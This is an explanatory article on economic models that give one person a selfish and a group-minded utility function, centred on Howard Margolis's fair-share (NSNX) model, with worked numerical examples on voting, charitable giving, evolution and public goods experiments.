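# Models that give one person two utility functions, one selfish and one moral or group-minded

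## What is a multiple-utility model, and what was it meant to explain?

In a multiple-utility model, a type of model in economics or philosophy, one person has two or more utility functions and a rule for settling conflicts between them. Usually there are two. Self-utility (S) scores the person's options by their own interest alone. Group utility (G) scores the same options by what the person takes to be good for some group, such as a union, a town or a country. The American social scientist Howard Margolis presented a leading example in *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality* (1982) to explain why people volunteer, give money away, and vote when a single vote hardly counts. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the economist Amartya Sen had related worries about the standard picture of motivation and proposed different changes to it.

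Few dispute that people feel a pull between their own interest and the common good, but economists disagree about whether describing that pull requires a second utility function. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how much a single function can already describe.

### One function, any motive

A utility function is a numerical score for options such that the option chosen is the one with the highest score. It need not measure pleasure. It stands in for a ranking, and the ranking has to meet some conditions, which Anthony Downs listed in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), an early attempt to analyse elections with the tools of economics. A rational person, in his sense, can always reach a decision. She ranks every option against every other, as better, worse or equally good. Her ranking is transitive: if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to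 water. She picks the highest-ranked option available, and she picks it again whenever the same options come up. Anyone can turn such a ranking of a short list into numbers, say 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. Scores of 300, 20 and −5 would do equally well, because only the order matters. (The gaps between scores start to matter when outcomes are uncertain and the person weighs each by its probability, as in the voting sums below.)

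None of this specifies whose interest the ranking serves. Downs applied "rational" only to means, not ends, and his example was a monk who rationally empties his mind of logical thought to contemplate God. In *The Calculus of Consent*, a founding work in the economic study of politics, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) likewise allowed the individual in their models to be an egoist, an altruist or any mixture of the two.

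In practice economists tend to assume selfishness anyway, and Downs did too. He also explained why theorists like to give each person a single goal. If a person has several goals, the means to one may block another, leaving no unique rational course of action. A multiple-utility model allows for this conflict and uses a combination rule to turn the two utilities into one choice.

*Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (2010), a post on the blog Crawl Across the Ocean, sets out four assumptions that Margolis thought the usual model contained. The person is narrowly self-interested. He cares only about who ends up with which goods, and not about how they got them or what part he played. He thinks that the best thing for society is for everyone to get what they want. And he has only one utility function. The rival approach, extended utility, drops the first assumption, or the first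 three, but keeps the single utility function and adds moral concerns to it as further arguments. Margolis gave up the single function as well.

### Free-riding, and the vote that almost never counts

A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for it. Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, gives the British lifeboat service as an example. Donors pay for it, but they get no priority in a rescue. Free-riding means taking the benefit and leaving others to pay.

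Suppose 100 people can each put $10 into a common project, and every $10 contributed produces 50 cents of benefit for each of them, or $50 in all. If everyone contributes, each person ends up $40 ahead. But a person gets back only 50 cents from their own $10, so someone who holds back while the other 99 contribute ends up $49.50 ahead. A purely self-interested person would therefore hold back, and if all 100 do so, there is no project.

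Voting has the same structure, with much worse odds. The standard formula for the net gain from voting is pB − c, where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the preferred result is worth to the voter, and c is the cost of going to vote. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) considers an election with a million voters in which each candidate expects between 47 and 53 percent. The margin could fall anywhere in a range of 120,000 votes, or 12 percent of the electorate, so the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 120,000. If victory is worth $10,000 to the voter personally, the expected gain is $10,000 ÷ 120,000, or a little over 8 cents, which is less than half an hour of anyone's time is worth.

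A single vote is even less likely to decide a national election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the odds a week before the 2008 US presidential election. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, and voters in the four most favourable states had a chance of about 1 in 10 million. At the average odds, a voter who values the time and trouble of voting at $10 would need to value victory at $600 million or more for the trip to be worthwhile. The paradox of voting is that tens of millions of people vote anyway.

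One reply is that if everybody reasoned like this, nobody would vote, and then a single vote would decide the election. That is true, but Edlin and colleagues cite models of purely selfish voters in which this feedback still leaves turnout below 1 percent in a large election. Another reply is that people enjoy voting, or feel better for having done a duty, so the net cost c is negative. This is probably right about some voters, but it doesn't by itself explain why turnout rises in close elections and presidential ones.

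Edlin and colleagues prefer to explain voting by letting the voter care about other people. They replace B with B_self + αN·B_soc, where N is the number of people the result affects, B_soc is the average benefit the voter thinks each of them would get, and α is the weight she gives others' benefit relative to her own. As the electorate grows, her chance of deciding the result falls, but the number of people who stand to gain rises proportionally, so the two effects roughly cancel. In their example, a third of the population votes and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen. One vote is then worth an expected $250 to other people, whatever the size of the country. A voter who weights others' benefit at a tenth of her own should vote if the trip costs her less than $25.

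The cancelling depends on p shrinking no faster than 1 divided by the number of voters. Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), gives a short proof that p can't be much lower than that if the election is not a foregone conclusion and the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak.

The paradox of voting is strong evidence against pure selfishness but weak evidence for a second utility function, since a single function with a social term can explain the basic decision to vote. But Bernhardt, Bouton and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirically-Grounded Theory of Voting Based on Prosocial Motives*, report that existing models fail to match several facts about turnout. In their own model, a citizen gets more out of voting when she expects more of her fellow supporters to vote. If she only wanted her side to win,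 she would often have less reason to vote in that case, because her allies' votes would make her own less necessary. Her motive looks more like a wish to take part.

### Wanting others to have more, and wanting to have done one's part

Margolis based his case on a distinction between two kinds of unselfish motive, called "goods" and "participation" altruism in an appendix to his book. Goods altruism is wanting other people to have more, while participation altruism is wanting to have done one's own part. The two motives lead to very different behaviour when other people give.

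The blog post *Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 1* retells his example of a man named Smith, who is about to give $10 to his favourite charity when he learns that someone else has just given it $10. If Smith only wanted the charity to have $10 more, he can now keep his money, but few people would think this way.

This account is slightly oversimplified, because a goods altruist might still give something. Suppose Smith has $100, and his utility is 0.9 times the logarithm of what he keeps plus 0.1 times the logarithm of everything the charity receives from anyone. (The logarithm makes each further dollar count for less than the one before.) If other people give R dollars, his best gift is 10 − 0.9R dollars. When nobody else gives, he gives $10. When a stranger gives $10, he gives $1, and the charity ends up with $11 rather than $20. Once others give more than about $11.11, he gives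 nothing. With an income of $50,000, the cut-off would be about $5,600. Any sizeable charity takes in far more than that from other people, so a goods altruist of this kind would never give to one.

The logarithms are only for convenience. Sugden notes that the direction of the result requires only that a person does not cut private consumption as her income rises. When many people contribute to a public good and one of them gives more, the others reduce their gifts by almost the same total amount. He argues that making people more altruistic in the goods sense doesn't remove the difficulty, because each person's welfare then becomes another public good to which everybody would prefer somebody else to contribute.

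Judging by the numbers, I think a difference in leverage explains why caring about others was enough in the voting result but not here.

By the figures above, a $25 trip produces $250 of expected benefit for other people, so a weight of one tenth on their benefit is enough to justify the trip. A $25 gift produces closer to $25 of benefit, which at the same weight is worth $2.50 to the giver.

If the second term of Smith's utility contains his own gift instead of the charity's total, he gives $10 whatever anyone else does. *Why Do People Give?*, Vesterlund's survey of the economics of charity, uses this contrast as a test. If donors care about what the charity produces, they should give less when others give more. If they care about something private, such as the feeling of having done their share, other people's gifts should make no difference. Most of the studies she reviews are closer to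 the second prediction. She rightly calls this result extreme, since a donor with only the private motive would not care whether the charity did any good. Margolis's fair-share model includes both motives. G covers the good of the group, and the wish to do one's part enters through the weights, since the weight on self-interest rises with the share of resources a person has already given.

Smith's revised utility is still a single function. Sugden concluded that a theory of why people do not free-ride must abandon utility maximisation, but that seems too strong if a person can have a taste for contributing. It is harder to say whether such a taste explains the gift or only redescribes it.

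### The same person in business and in office

Margolis also wanted to explain a puzzle, the "paradox of bifurcated man", which he attributed to Buchanan and Tullock. Economists traditionally described people in markets as pursuing private gain, while political theorists described the same people in politics as seeking the public interest. In their chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, Buchanan and Tullock complained that nobody had properly examined the assumption that a person must "shift his psychological and moral gears" when moving between the two. They conceded that people may often do so, but they modelled the citizen as a utility maximiser in both settings.

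*Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* gives a methodological reason for that choice in its discussion of symmetry. A theorist who uses one account of motivation for markets and another for politics cannot isolate the effect of changing the institution.

Margolis agreed that there should be one consistent account of behaviour, but denied that it had to describe people as equally selfish everywhere. In a passage that Crawl Across the Ocean quotes, he says that a producer in a competitive market can do little except sell what customers will pay for, while a senior official's decisions can affect a whole society. The same person can therefore be close to a pure profit maximiser in business, a rather casual voter, and a careful public servant.

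Suppose a man's character leads him to value a unit of G at a tenth of a unit of S wherever he works, and an extra hour of public-spirited effort reduces his S by 50 units. In his firm, the hour would add 20 units to G, which he values at 2 units of S, so he doesn't bother. In the ministry, it would add 10,000 units to G, which he values at 1,000 units of S, so he works late.

But this example uses a fixed weight, and a fixed weighted sum of S and G is one utility function with two terms. The bifurcated man, like the voter, challenges the assumption that people are selfish more than the assumption that they have a single utility function. In *QRE, NSNX and the Paradox of Voting*, Margolis (2007) nevertheless maintained the stronger claim that people have "irreducibly dual utility functions". He called their motivation NSNX, for "neither selfish nor exploited".

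Crawl Across the Ocean also credits the model with predicting the result of a well-known experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Players behaved very differently when experimenters called it the "Community Game" rather than the "Wall Street Game". This result supports the model less than it seems to, because the payoffs, and therefore the ratio of group benefit to private cost, were the same under both names. The model fits only if the name changed what players considered their group, or what they thought others would do.

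### Ways of combining two utilities

Much therefore hangs on the combination rule. The main candidates are these.

| Combination rule | How it settles a conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Adds S and G in constant proportions | A voter counts others' benefit at a tenth of her own, every time |
| Changing weight | Adds them in proportions that depend on what the person has already done | A donor who gave in January turns down the same appeal in June |
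| Strict priority | Lets one utility or moral rule exclude options before the other chooses | A worker pays his union subscription because the others have, then spends the rest as he likes |
| Ranking of rankings | Ranks whole preference orderings, from better to worse ones to have | A commuter drives, but thinks more highly of the ordering that puts the bus first |
| Costly self-control | Charges a cost for resisting the selfish option | A tired man keeps the extra change that he would have handed back in the morning |

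Edlin and colleagues use the fixed weight. Sugden offers a version of strict priority, in which people pursue their own interest but accept an obligation not to free-ride while others in their group are contributing. Sen calls the ranking of rankings a meta-ranking. The last row has a precursor in *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, where Buchanan and Tullock treat moral restraint as a scarce effort that good institutions should economise on.

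### Preference learners

The choice of rule also matters to anyone who wants to infer a person's preferences. A preference learner is a system that uses people's choices, ratings or behaviour to estimate what they want, then uses the estimate to predict or to act. Examples include a shop's recommendation software and a chatbot's training procedure when it relies on people's ratings of answers. The simplest design gives each option a single score, fitted so that the options people choose score higher than those they reject.

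The donor in the table gives in January and refuses in June. A learner that fits one fixed score to "give $50" has to treat one of those choices as a mistake or average the two, which wrongly describes her as lukewarm both times. A learner with S, G and a changing weight can attribute both choices to the same stable person. A learner with one function can do this too if its designers include her past gifts among the inputs, and the two designs might predict her next gift equally well.

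One-function and two-function models may lead the system to act differently in a new setting. Suppose the system has watched the businessman only at work, where S decides nearly everything, and he then asks for help with a decision in public office. If it has fitted one function to his business choices, without a separate G, it will treat profit as his goal in office too. A system with a separate G can at least represent the missing motive, although his business choices may have given it almost no evidence of that motive's strength.

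## How does Margolis's fair-share model decide how much a person gives?

Howard Margolis's fair-share model describes how a person divides a budget between herself and her group. What she has already given affects how she weighs the next request, so a donor who gives in January may turn down the same appeal in June. Her "fair share" is the amount at which she, by her own judgment, stops giving.

### Two agents and one budget

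Margolis imagines that a man named Smith contains two agents. S-Smith values only Smith's own welfare and scores options by S, while G-Smith values the general welfare as Smith perceives it and scores them by G. Smith has a single stock of money, time and effort, and each unit goes to either S-Smith's purposes or G-Smith's.

The agents do not fight over the budget. They only supply scores, and Smith allocates the next unit by two rules, which Crawl Across the Ocean quotes. The first is that the larger the share of his resources he has already spent unselfishly, the more weight he gives to his selfish interests. The second is that the more good the next unit would do the group, compared with the good it would do him, the more he tends to give it. (Temptation and willpower are a separate matter. Margolis has an appendix on how the model interacts with what he calls the "inner struggle" of the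 economist Thomas Schelling.)

Write G′ for what one more unit would add to G if Smith gave it, and S′ for what it would add to S if he kept it. Let W be the weight on self-interest. Smith gives the unit if G′ is larger than W × S′ and keeps it otherwise, so he stops where

G′/S′ = W.

If W is 2, a person gives away a unit only if it would add at least twice as much to G as to S.

As Smith gives more, W rises by the first rule, while G′/S′ usually falls because he gives up things he would hardly miss before things he badly wants. The two can therefore cross only once, and he stops giving at that point. If W already exceeds G′/S′ before he has given anything, he gives nothing.

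Crawl Across the Ocean describes the balance more simply, as the point where the marginal value of public spending to G-Smith equals the marginal value of selfish spending to S-Smith. This description omits the weight, W. Taken literally, it fixes W at 1 and removes the first rule, which is the distinctive part of the model.

### A worked example

The two rules determine the direction of each change but not its size, so any numerical example needs invented functions. The ones below are not Margolis's.

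Smith has an income of 100. S is the logarithm of the amount he keeps, so S′ is 1 divided by that amount. Each unit he gives adds 0.02 to G, however much he gives. W is 1 + 10 × (the share of income he gives).

Before he has given anything, S′ is 0.01, so G′/S′ is 2. W is only 1, and he gives the first unit. After he has given 4 units, the ratio is 1.92 and W is 1.4, so he carries on. If he gave 12, the ratio would be 1.76 and W would be 2.2, which is too far. The balance for a gift of g is

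0.02 × (100 − g) = 1 + 0.1g,

and g comes to 8.3.

Three changes to the example show what the gift responds to.

| Case | G′/S′ at the first unit | W at the first unit | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Each unit does the group twice as much good | 4 | 1 | 21.4 |
| Income is 200 instead of 100 | 4 | 1 | 42.9 |
| Smith has already given 10% of his income | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last case Smith faces the original menu again, with 100 to divide, but his earlier gift has already raised W to 2, so the first unit is no longer worth giving. (If the earlier gift came out of the same 100, he has 90 left, the ratio is 1.8, and he is further from giving.) His values are the same as in the starting case, where he would have stopped at 8.3 percent, but he has already given more than that.

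He gives the same total whether he gives all at once or in instalments. If he gives 5 in the morning and the same charity asks again in the afternoon, he has 95 left and W is 1.5. He reaches the balance after giving another 3.3, for the same total of 8.3. A more urgent cause can still lead him to give more after he has done his share. If he has given 10 out of his 100 and then a flood makes each unit twice as useful, he gives another 11.4, for the total of 21.4 shown in the second row.

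Doubling Smith's income also raises the share he gives to 21.4 percent, exactly as doubling the benefit does. At any given share, giving another unit of money now lowers S by half as much, because the logarithm makes money matter less to someone who has more of it. The rule for W doesn't cause the increase, since W depends only on the share. If money were worth as much to Smith at 200 as at 100, he would give the same share at both incomes. So the prediction that richer people give a larger proportion, which Crawl Across the Ocean reports as a consequence of the model, depends on the extra assumption, common in economics, that money matters less to people who have more of it. It also depends on how much good additional money does the group. If each additional unit did less good than the last, the rich man's share might not rise.

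Margolis built a speculative account of caste on this prediction. Early in a society's history, people inclined to public action organise the irrigation or the army. They keep some of the resulting gains and become richer, so they give a larger share of their resources to public affairs, which brings them more power and wealth. After some generations, nobles and commoners seem to have different characters, although both have the same two sets of concerns. Similarly, in the example, a man with an income of 50 and the same S, G and rule for W as Smith gives nothing, while a man with 200 gives 42.9, so an onlooker would call the first mean and the second noble. But the historical pattern is weak evidence for the model, because a ruling class that was merely enriching itself would also call its work public service.

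### What the rising weight changes

If W stayed at 1.83 instead of rising, Smith would still give 8.3 in the starting case, because W reaches 1.83 there. But he would react very differently to changes. If each unit did the group twice as much good, he would give 54.2, compared with 21.4 in the fair-share model. If each unit did a tenth less good, he would give nothing, whereas in the fair-share model he would cut back from 8.3 to 6.8.

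A rising weight therefore makes Smith's giving steadier as the need changes. He gives more when the need grows, but each extra unit makes him more reluctant to give the next. If the need shrinks, he gives less, which leaves him more willing to give the units that are still needed.

In the earlier charity example, a man who cared only about the charity's total nearly stopped giving once a stranger gave. Other people's gifts affect the fair-share Smith only by changing how much good another unit would do. In the worked example they don't change it, because G rises by 0.02 per unit however much anyone gives. If other people's gifts made his own a tenth less useful, he would cut his gift to 6.8. He responds less to others' gifts than the man who cares only about the total, but more than someone who gives purely for the satisfaction of giving.

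### Would natural selection produce this rule?

Margolis gave the first rule an evolutionary justification so that it would not look like a convenient invention. Altruism is a puzzle for natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of sterile worker ants and bees, which spend their lives caring for the colony and leave no offspring. Darwin still argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that morality could evolve. Hodgson (2013), in *The Evolution of Morality and the End of Economic Man*, calls this argument powerful and says that modern research essentially supports it.

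Margolis argues that limited altruism should be easier to maintain over many generations than unlimited altruism. A person with unlimited altruism keeps no record of past sacrifices, so selfish neighbours can go on taking from him. A person with limited altruism keeps count, and each sacrifice makes him less willing to make another.

A limit on sacrifice reduces the giver's disadvantage but doesn't reverse it. The standard reason, given in The Chronicle of Higher Education (2015), is that selection works on how well an individual does relative to its neighbours, and any sacrifice for the group leaves the individual relatively worse off. Something else has to offset this disadvantage, and the obvious candidate is group selection, in which groups with more altruists grow faster than other groups.

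In an invented example, two groups have 100 members each, with 80 givers in the first and 20 in the second. Everyone would have 10 offspring if nobody gave. Giving reduces a giver's own offspring by one but adds 5 to his group, shared equally among all 100 members, including him. In the first group, givers have 13 offspring each and selfish members have 14. In the second, givers have 10 and selfish members have 11. Givers fall from 80 percent to 78.8 percent of the first group and from 20 percent to 18.5 percent of the second. Yet they rise from 50 percent to 51.7 percent of the whole population, because the first group has grown more. The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming in which givers are again concentrated. Otherwise, selfish members eventually take over both groups.

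The same example also raises a difficulty for Margolis's preference for limited altruism. If each giver sacrifices five times as much, for five times the benefit, givers lose ground faster inside each group, falling to 76.9 percent and 14.3 percent. But their share of the whole population rises further, to 55 percent. Limiting the sacrifice makes givers harder for their neighbours to exploit, but it also reduces their group's advantage over other groups. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly groups mix and on whether further sacrifices bring smaller returns.

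Generosity could also evolve without group selection. Helping relatives can spread because relatives share genes, and helping in public can benefit the helper if people prefer to deal with known helpers. The first would favour generosity to kin, and the second generosity when someone is watching. Neither leads very naturally to a G that covers a whole country and gets people to cast secret ballots. Groups could also compete through their customs, with successful customs spreading by imitation or conquest, which would not require any genetic difference between givers and others. So the argument doesn't strictly need genetic group selection, but a concern for large groups of strangers does seem to require either some kind of competition between groups or a habit that evolved in small groups and now misfires in large ones.

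Margolis insisted that the motive itself is not disguised selfishness. In *Altruism and Darwinian rationality* (2003), a short reply to Rachlin, he complained about the "already long list" of attempts to reduce social motivation to a roundabout form of self-interest. His view is consistent with an evolutionary explanation, because a disposition can spread by benefiting the people who have it even if they are not thinking about the benefit, just as parents can love their children without caring how many descendants they have.

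Even if selection favours limited altruism, it's unclear why the limit should come from a weight that rises with one's own giving. The fixed weight of 1.83 also produced a limited gift, because S′ rises as Smith runs short of money. The strongest argument for a rising weight is probably that it limits the loss when people exaggerate their needs. If a neighbour falsely convinces Smith that the need has doubled, he loses 54.2 with the fixed weight and 21.4 with the fair-share weight. But a man who never gives more than a tenth of his income loses only 10, and a man who gives only when others do is better protected against free-riders.

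The fair-share rule has no direct protection against free-riders. W depends on what Smith has given, not on what his neighbours have given. If they all stop contributing and the need becomes more urgent as a result, G′ rises and Smith gives more. The rule limits how far they can exploit him, but it doesn't make him stop giving when they stop. Sugden's obligation, which lapses when others stop contributing, handles this case better. A rising weight works better when the need is real and nobody else has responded yet, since somebody has to give first. Evolution might have favoured either rule or a mixture, depending on how often our ancestors met real emergencies and how often they met cheats. The Darwinian argument therefore makes Margolis's first rule plausible, along with several others.

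### The businessman and the minister

In the model, the paradox of bifurcated man arises because the same person, following the same rules, faces very different values of G′/S′ in different settings. For the man in the earlier example, the ratio for an extra hour of public-spirited effort was 0.4 in his firm and 200 in his ministry. His fixed weight of a tenth on G is equivalent to a W of 10, so he worked late only in the ministry, where the ratio exceeded W.

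Margolis blamed competition for the low ratio in business, citing Ford's attempt to promote car safety features in the mid-1950s. Crawl Across the Ocean objects that Margolis stressed competition in the market without adding that officials can pursue the public interest partly because they face so little competition. The objection seems right, because a minister who will lose office unless she pleases a narrow interest is in a similar position to a producer in a competitive market.

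Changes in the weight W have very little effect on these choices. W would have to fall below 0.4 before the man gave the hour to his firm's public-spirited projects, or rise above 200 before he went home early from the ministry. Changes in W matter more when the ratio lies between those two values. Suppose a local school asks him to sit on a committee, and the ratio for that is 12. He accepts if his W is 10, but declines if a hard year in the ministry has raised it to 15.

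Because W depends on everything a person has given, the model predicts that public service in one part of life makes him less generous in the others. A businessman who has spent all day making money should be easier to recruit for the school committee than an official who has spent it serving the public. It would be awkward for the model if public-spirited officials were also the most active volunteers, although a defender could reply that they had a lower W to begin with.

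### Who is the group, what is a gift, and where does W come from?

G is the good of the group as Smith perceives it, but the model does not define the group. It could be his family, his union, his country or everyone alive. If it is his country, a gift to famine relief abroad adds nothing to G and he will never make one, but if it is all of humanity, famine relief may add more to G than any local cause. Many people also belong to groups with conflicting interests. A strike may be good for a man's union and bad for his town, and he can't use a single G to judge it until he has decided how much weight to give each group.

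The model also leaves open what counts as giving, and this can change the result completely. Suppose Smith pays 10 of his 100 in tax. If he regards the tax as a contribution to the group, his W is already 2 and he gives nothing to charity. If he regards it as money the state has taken from him, his W is still 1, and he gives 6.7 of the remaining 90 (assuming W still depends on the share of the original 100 he has given). The 1982 book has an appendix on coerced and voluntary spending, so Margolis saw the issue. Similar questions arise about a nurse's low-paid work, the care of an elderly parent, and a donation that also gets the donor's name on a building. A donor who counts only gifts made since January also behaves very differently from one who still counts a large gift twenty years later.

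In the worked example, W starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 for each percent of income given, but both numbers are invented. Smith would give 14.3 if W rose half as fast and 4.5 if it rose twice as fast. The Darwinian argument supports a rising W, but it doesn't establish where W should start, how steeply it should rise, or why one person's should be higher than another's. W also depends on the units of G. Doubling both W and every number on Smith's G scale would leave all his choices unchanged, so "Smith has a high W" means nothing until someone has fixed the scale of G by other means.

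With this much freedom, a theorist could explain almost any single gift by choosing a suitable W afterwards. The model can be tested only on changes in giving. If an experimenter raises the benefit to the group, or gets someone to give and then asks again, the model predicts whether the gift will rise or fall, provided that the person's idea of the group and of what counts as giving stays the same.

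### From fair share to NSNX

Margolis kept working on the model for 25 years. He restated it in "Dual Utilities and Rational Choice", a chapter in *Beyond Self-Interest*. He later named the motivation NSNX, for "neither selfish nor exploited", which describes the balance point quite well. A person who stops giving while G′/S′ is still above W has reason to feel selfish, and one who keeps giving after it falls below W has reason to feel exploited. The two rules do not require him to check whether others are doing their part, though the name might suggest it.

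Margolis's later work kept the two utilities and the Darwinian argument for the rule that connects them. In *Cognition and Extended (NSNX) Rational Choice*, Margolis (2004) called the theory a "neoDarwinian model of cooperation" and applied it to archived data from public goods experiments, in which players divide money between themselves and a common fund. His 2007 book added a theory of the errors people make in situations far outside their ordinary experience, such as a laboratory game with anonymous strangers. It also discusses cognitive illusions and Darwin's remarks on the origins of moral concern. A player may misjudge how much good his contribution does, or treat the game as something more familiar. Allowing for such errors is realistic, but it gives the theorist another way to account for results that don't fit the model, besides the freedom to choose W.

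The other addition extended the model from one person's choice to a whole society's. In *Social Motivation, Self-Interest, and Social Change*, Margolis (2000) combined NSNX with a diagram Schelling had devised for choices that depend on what other people choose. The horizontal axis shows how many people have picked one of two options, such as joining a protest. One line shows how attractive joining is at each level of participation, and another shows the same for staying at home. Where the joining line is higher, more people join, and where it is lower, people drop out. The lines may cross at a tipping point. Just below it participation collapses, and just above it participation grows until nearly everyone has joined. Margolis called his version the "S-diagram" and meant it for situations in which people contest the outcome, such as new institutions, changing norms and revolutions.

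In an example with invented numbers, a block of flats has 100 tenants, and each can spend one evening a week on a campaign for repairs. Each evening takes 1 unit of S from the tenant. It adds 3 units to G if everybody takes part, and proportionally less if fewer do, because the landlord ignores a small campaign. The tenants' values of W range evenly from 1 to 2, since some have already given more to other causes. If 30 tenants are active, G′/S′ is 0.9, which is below everyone's W, so all 30 drop out. If 60 are active, the ratio is 1.8, which is above the W of 80 tenants, so 80 take part. The ratio then rises to 2.4, which is above everyone's W, so all 100 join. The tipping point is 50 active tenants, above which the campaign grows and below which it shrinks.

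Suppose a burst pipe floods the building, so each evening of campaigning does twice as much good as before, while the tenants' characters stay the same. The tipping point falls from 50 active tenants to 20. With 30 active, the ratio is 1.8, so 80 want to take part, and soon everybody does. In an ordinary month, a campaign with 30 active tenants would have failed.

The first rule can later undo the campaign. Suppose the pipe has been mended, each evening again adds at most 3 units to G, and a year of meetings has raised everyone's W by 1.5, to between 2.5 and 3.5. At full attendance the ratio is 3, so the half of the tenants whose W is above 3 stay at home. That reduces the ratio to 1.5, which is below everyone's W, and the other half give up too. The campaign collapses because the tenants are tired, although they all want the repairs as much as ever.

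Tipping also depends on details that the theory doesn't supply. It requires contributions to reinforce one another. If they instead replace one another, as when donors pay for a lifeboat that needs only a fixed sum, each contribution makes the next less useful, and participation settles at a middle level. Tipping also depends on how much people differ. If the tenants' values of W still averaged 1.5 but were spread evenly from 0 to 3, then under the original numbers any level of participation would sustain itself, whether 30 tenants were active or 60, and there would be no tipping point.

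Tipping and cascades don't require a second utility function. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Social Reinforcement*, show that they follow whenever people's actions reinforce each other, whatever their motives, so pressure to conform is enough. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a threshold model of norm change in a large laboratory experiment and noted that a lack of experimental data had made it hard to judge between competing models. NSNX can add a reason for the thresholds to move. A person who has just made a large sacrifice for an unrelated cause should need to see more people taking part before joining the next campaign, which a simple taste for conformity would not predict.

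## Do people give as the fair-share model predicts, and do simpler models do as well?

Public goods experiments are well suited to testing the fair-share model because the experimenter controls what each gift costs and how much good it does. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of such experiments, describes a simple one. Four students receive $5 each, and each can put any part of it in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar in the envelope therefore pays 50 cents to every student, including the one who gave it.

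A selfish player gives nothing, while the group does best if everyone gives $5 and ends up with $10. Ledyard reports that some players give nothing, some give everything and some give something in between. Total contributions are usually between $8 and $12 out of a possible $20.

Gifts of only part of the $5 are the most interesting for the fair-share model, because a player with a fixed W has no reason to stop partway. Each dollar given costs the giver 50 cents and brings the others $1.50. If G counts the money that the others receive, G′/S′ is 3 for every dollar, so a player with a fixed W of 2 should give all $5 and one with a fixed W of 4 should give nothing. But if W starts at 1 and rises by 0.8 with each dollar given, it reaches 3 at $2.50, and the player stops there.

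This explanation works only if the player treats the $5 as a separate budget. If he measures his giving against savings of $5,000, a $5 gift hardly changes W, and he should give all of it. People may well treat money from an experimenter as a separate budget, but Margolis's two rules don't require them to. A single utility function can also produce a halfway gift if each further dollar given brings less satisfaction than the last.

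### Margolis's tests on old data

In his 2004 article, Margolis ran three tests on archived data from two prominent series of public goods experiments. He reported that each test supported a conjecture drawn from his model but also revealed a "cognitive complication". In the working-paper version, he called the results "three novel regularities". He had originally titled the paper "Two Tests for 'NSNX' Effects in Cooperation Experiments" and added further results when he revised it.

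Three successes out of three are encouraging, particularly because he used data from established experiments. But a theorist working with old data has a lot of freedom to choose which patterns to look for, and a complication in every test suggests that the rule did not fully describe what the players were doing. The evidence would be more convincing if someone predicted both the gifts and the complications before collecting new data.

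Mistakes are a serious problem in these games because they can look like generosity. A selfish player's best gift is zero and nobody can give less, so any slip raises contributions. Palfrey and Prisbrey, in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, note that players regularly depart from the choice that would pay them most whatever the others did. Sometimes they seem to give up money to be nice, but at least as often to be mean. Caring about G could explain the niceness but not the meanness, while confusion could explain some of both.

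*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports on 616 participants at Swiss universities. Contributions fell further when players received information about their payoffs, as they would if players were learning how to earn more. Information about other people's behaviour had little or no effect. This fits the fair-share rule quite well, because W depends on a person's own gifts, not on other people's. The effect of payoff information is harder to reconcile with the rule, because seeing one's earnings should change neither W nor G′/S′ unless the player had misjudged the game to begin with.

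The decline alone is harder to interpret. Suppose players receive $5 in each of ten rounds and W rises as in the earlier example. A player who compares his gifts with the money he has received so far gives $2.50 in every round. A player who counts the whole $50 from the start gives $5 in each of the first five rounds, decides he has done his share, and then gives nothing. A group containing both kinds of player would give less over time even if nobody learned anything.

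### Warm glow and homo moralis

In the economist James Andreoni's theory of warm glow, a person gets satisfaction from giving, whatever other people give. An example is the charity donor whose utility included his own gift, and who gave a tenth of his $100 regardless of what others did. If a flood makes each dollar twice as useful, he still gives $10, whereas Smith, who follows the fair-share model, raised his gift from 8.3 to 21.4.

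A donor's response to his own earlier gifts is a weaker test of the two models. If the warm-glow donor's satisfaction depends on his total giving for the year, he gives $10 in January and nothing in June, just like a fair-share donor. If each gift brings a separate glow, he gives another $9 out of his remaining $90. An experimenter would have to ask for a second gift and also vary how much good it would do. Only the fair-share donor should both give less after the first gift and give more again when the need grows.

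Homo moralis, a model by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, describes a different kind of moral motive. The person asks what would happen if other people acted as she does. Alger and Laslier (2021), in *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth*, give her utility in a two-player game as

(1 − κ) × her payoff + κ × her payoff if the other player did the same as her.

The number κ is her degree of morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she chooses whatever would be best for her if both players chose it. She doesn't have to believe that the other player will copy her. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) stress in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* that κ describes her preferences, not her expectations.

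Suppose two players have 100 points each, and each must keep or contribute all of them. The experimenter multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally. Each player ends up with 160 if both contribute and 100 if neither does. If only one contributes, he gets 80 and the other gets 180. When the other player contributes, a homo moralis scores contributing at 160 and keeping at (1 − κ) × 180 + κ × 100, so she contributes if κ is above 0.25. When the other player keeps his points, she scores contributing at (1 − κ) × 80 + κ × 160 and keeping at 100, so the threshold is again 0.25.

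An ordinary altruist has the same threshold. By contributing, he loses 20 points and the other player gains 80, so he contributes if he gives the other player's points more than a quarter of the weight he gives his own. The fair-share player makes her first contribution if W is below 4, which is the same condition with the ratio inverted. Three quite different accounts of morality therefore lead to the same condition for this choice, and for the first choice in any game of this kind, where each contribution does the same amount of good however many others are made.

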